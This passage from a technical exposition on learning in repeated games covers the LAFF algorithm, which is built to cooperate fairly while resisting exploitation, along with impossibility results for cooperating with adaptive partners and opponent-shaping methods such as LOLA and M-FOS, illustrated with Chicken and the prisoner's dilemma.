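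A cap on exploitability limits an agent's losses even if the agent does not detect the deception. Ganzfried and Sun suggest that an agent whose model may be wrong could play a restricted Nash response instead of a full best response. Li and Huang's certified version lost almost nothing to an opponent that used such deception.

Designing a learner that nobody can profitably manipulate in any game is much harder. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that an efficient method for doing this would also give an efficient way to approximate Nash equilibria in all two-player games. Approximating them to the required accuracy is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

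### What safe play means when interests overlap

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, always defecting guarantees 1 per round, the most that any policy can guarantee. But it gives up the 3 per round that each player could earn if both cooperated. When the players' interests overlap, a useful safe policy has to protect the agent from exploitation without ruling out cooperation.

*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Chicken. Each cell gives the agent's reward, then the opponent's.

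| Agent's move | Opponent gives way | Opponent stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Stands firm | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Always giving way guarantees 0.25, but it rewards an opponent for never giving way. If the players took turns, they would average 0.625 each. This is the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed rewards.

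DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), has a different target for each kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Target for the agent |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule based on recent play | Reward of the best response |
| Learns to respond to the agent and accepts any deal | Best deal for the agent |
| Learns to respond but insists on a fair deal | Egalitarian solution |
| May play in any way | Highest reward the agent can guarantee |

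LAFF is not told which kind of opponent it faces. It begins by learning a best response, then tries to enforce a selfish deal, returns to learning a best response, and then tries to enforce a fair deal. Its last resort is the safe policy. It moves to the next strategy whenever its average reward falls below the current target by more than a tolerance, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

To enforce a deal, LAFF punishes an opponent that breaks it. Let u be the opponent's average reward under the deal, s the reward it can guarantee on its own and d the most it can gain by breaking the deal once. A punishment of K rounds is enough if

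Ku ≥ Ks + d + ε,

where ε is a small positive margin. In the prisoner's dilemma above, u is 3, s is 1 and d is 2. One round of punishment only cancels the gain from defecting, while two rounds make defection a losing choice.

LAFF also stops learning a best response to a bully. In Chicken, the best response to an opponent that always stands firm is to give way and earn 0.25. With a fairness threshold of 0.625, LAFF detects that it is earning too little and plays its half of the turn-taking arrangement instead. It then averages 0.125, but the bully averages 0.5, less than it would get by cooperating. LAFF therefore earns less in order to make bullying unattractive, which works only if opponents, or the people choosing their algorithms, take the punishment into account.

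DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) against all these kinds of opponent, except fixed-rule opponents that give the agent less than its fairness threshold and opponents that would earn more than their fair share against LAFF's safe policy. If a fair deal is enforceable, an exploitative fixed-rule opponent can't average more than its fair share in the long run.

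Eight algorithms played a tournament of 11 games, each lasting 200,000 rounds. The table shows average rewards for some of the pairings. Bully keeps playing for an outcome that favours itself, while Q-learning just learns to respond to its opponent.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| LAFF and LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Bully and Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Bully and LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
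| Bully and Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |

When two players both used LAFF, neither could have earned more by switching to another algorithm in the tournament. The same was true of Bully paired with Q-learning, so the results don't show that people would necessarily settle on LAFF. In three games, LAFF's regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds against opponents it was designed to handle. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that this was because the rule for moving to the next target was hard to tune, or because the matches were too short. They also acknowledge that a fixed fairness threshold may prevent cooperation with an agent that has a different but reasonable idea of fairness.

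### Partners that also adapt

Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn to cooperate. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two equally good ways to coordinate, each worth 2 per round. The partner has settled on one, and if the agent ever tries the other, the partner switches permanently to a safe action that yields only 1. An agent that doesn't know which way the partner prefers can do no better than guess, which averages 1.5 per round.

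A more forgiving partner would let the agent recover from early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners with whom the long-run average reward for repeating any given action doesn't depend on what happened before the agent committed to it. A partner using fictitious play meets this condition in games where both players have the same rewards. But if the agent has played one action 1,000 times, it may have to play another more than 1,000 times before the partner follows, so a short trial would make the new action look useless.

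They prove that no learning algorithm can do as well as the best fixed action against every partner of this forgiving kind. The proof uses a game with N actions in which the players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. If the agent settles on one action, the partner can play randomly until that has almost certainly happened. From then on, the partner matches only the action the agent was least likely to settle on. The agent will usually have chosen another action, and earns 1/N on average.

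If the agent never stops exploring, the partner can play randomly for longer than the agent is likely to stay with any action. The agent always gives up too soon, although the partner would eventually have matched any action it kept playing. EXP3 is vulnerable to this, because its exploration rate keeps it trying every option. For algorithms that may either settle or keep exploring, the long-run loss in the worst case is still at least about

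½ ((N − 2)/N)²

per round. This is 0.32 with ten actions and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The partners in this proof know the agent's algorithm and use it to block a goal they are supposed to share. Real partners seldom have a reason to do this. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that future guarantees could be limited to partners who adapt rationally, for example by playing a best response to plausible beliefs about the agent.

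### Shaping what the other agent learns

An agent can also try to influence how its opponent learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) does this by anticipating the opponent's next learning step. An ordinary learner with policy weights θ₁ tries to increase its return J₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's weights θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead tries to increase

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂J₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

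where ∇₂J₂ is the direction that most increases the opponent's own return and η is the size of its learning step. In the prisoner's dilemma, returning cooperation makes cooperation more profitable for the opponent. LOLA takes into account that the opponent will then learn to cooperate more.

This calculation requires a model of the opponent's rewards and learning rule. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) avoids this requirement by treating each episode as a single move in a longer game. A second policy chooses how the agent plays each episode and learns from the total reward over many episodes in which the opponent is also learning.

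An agent can use the same influence to exploit a learner. Suppose the opponent in Chicken gives way 20% of the time. Giving way earns the agent 0.3 and standing firm earns 0.2, so an ordinary learner would move towards giving way. But if the agent stands firm more than two thirds of the time, the opponent does better by giving way. A shaping agent can therefore stand firm, accepting 0.2 at first, until the opponent learns to give way. The agent then earns close to 1 while the opponent gets 0.25. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's tournament, Bully gained a similar advantage over Q-learning by holding to its demands.

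Shaping can also fail if the other agent expects the shaping agent to back down, as in Gallego and colleagues' game of Chicken with LOQA, another shaping method.
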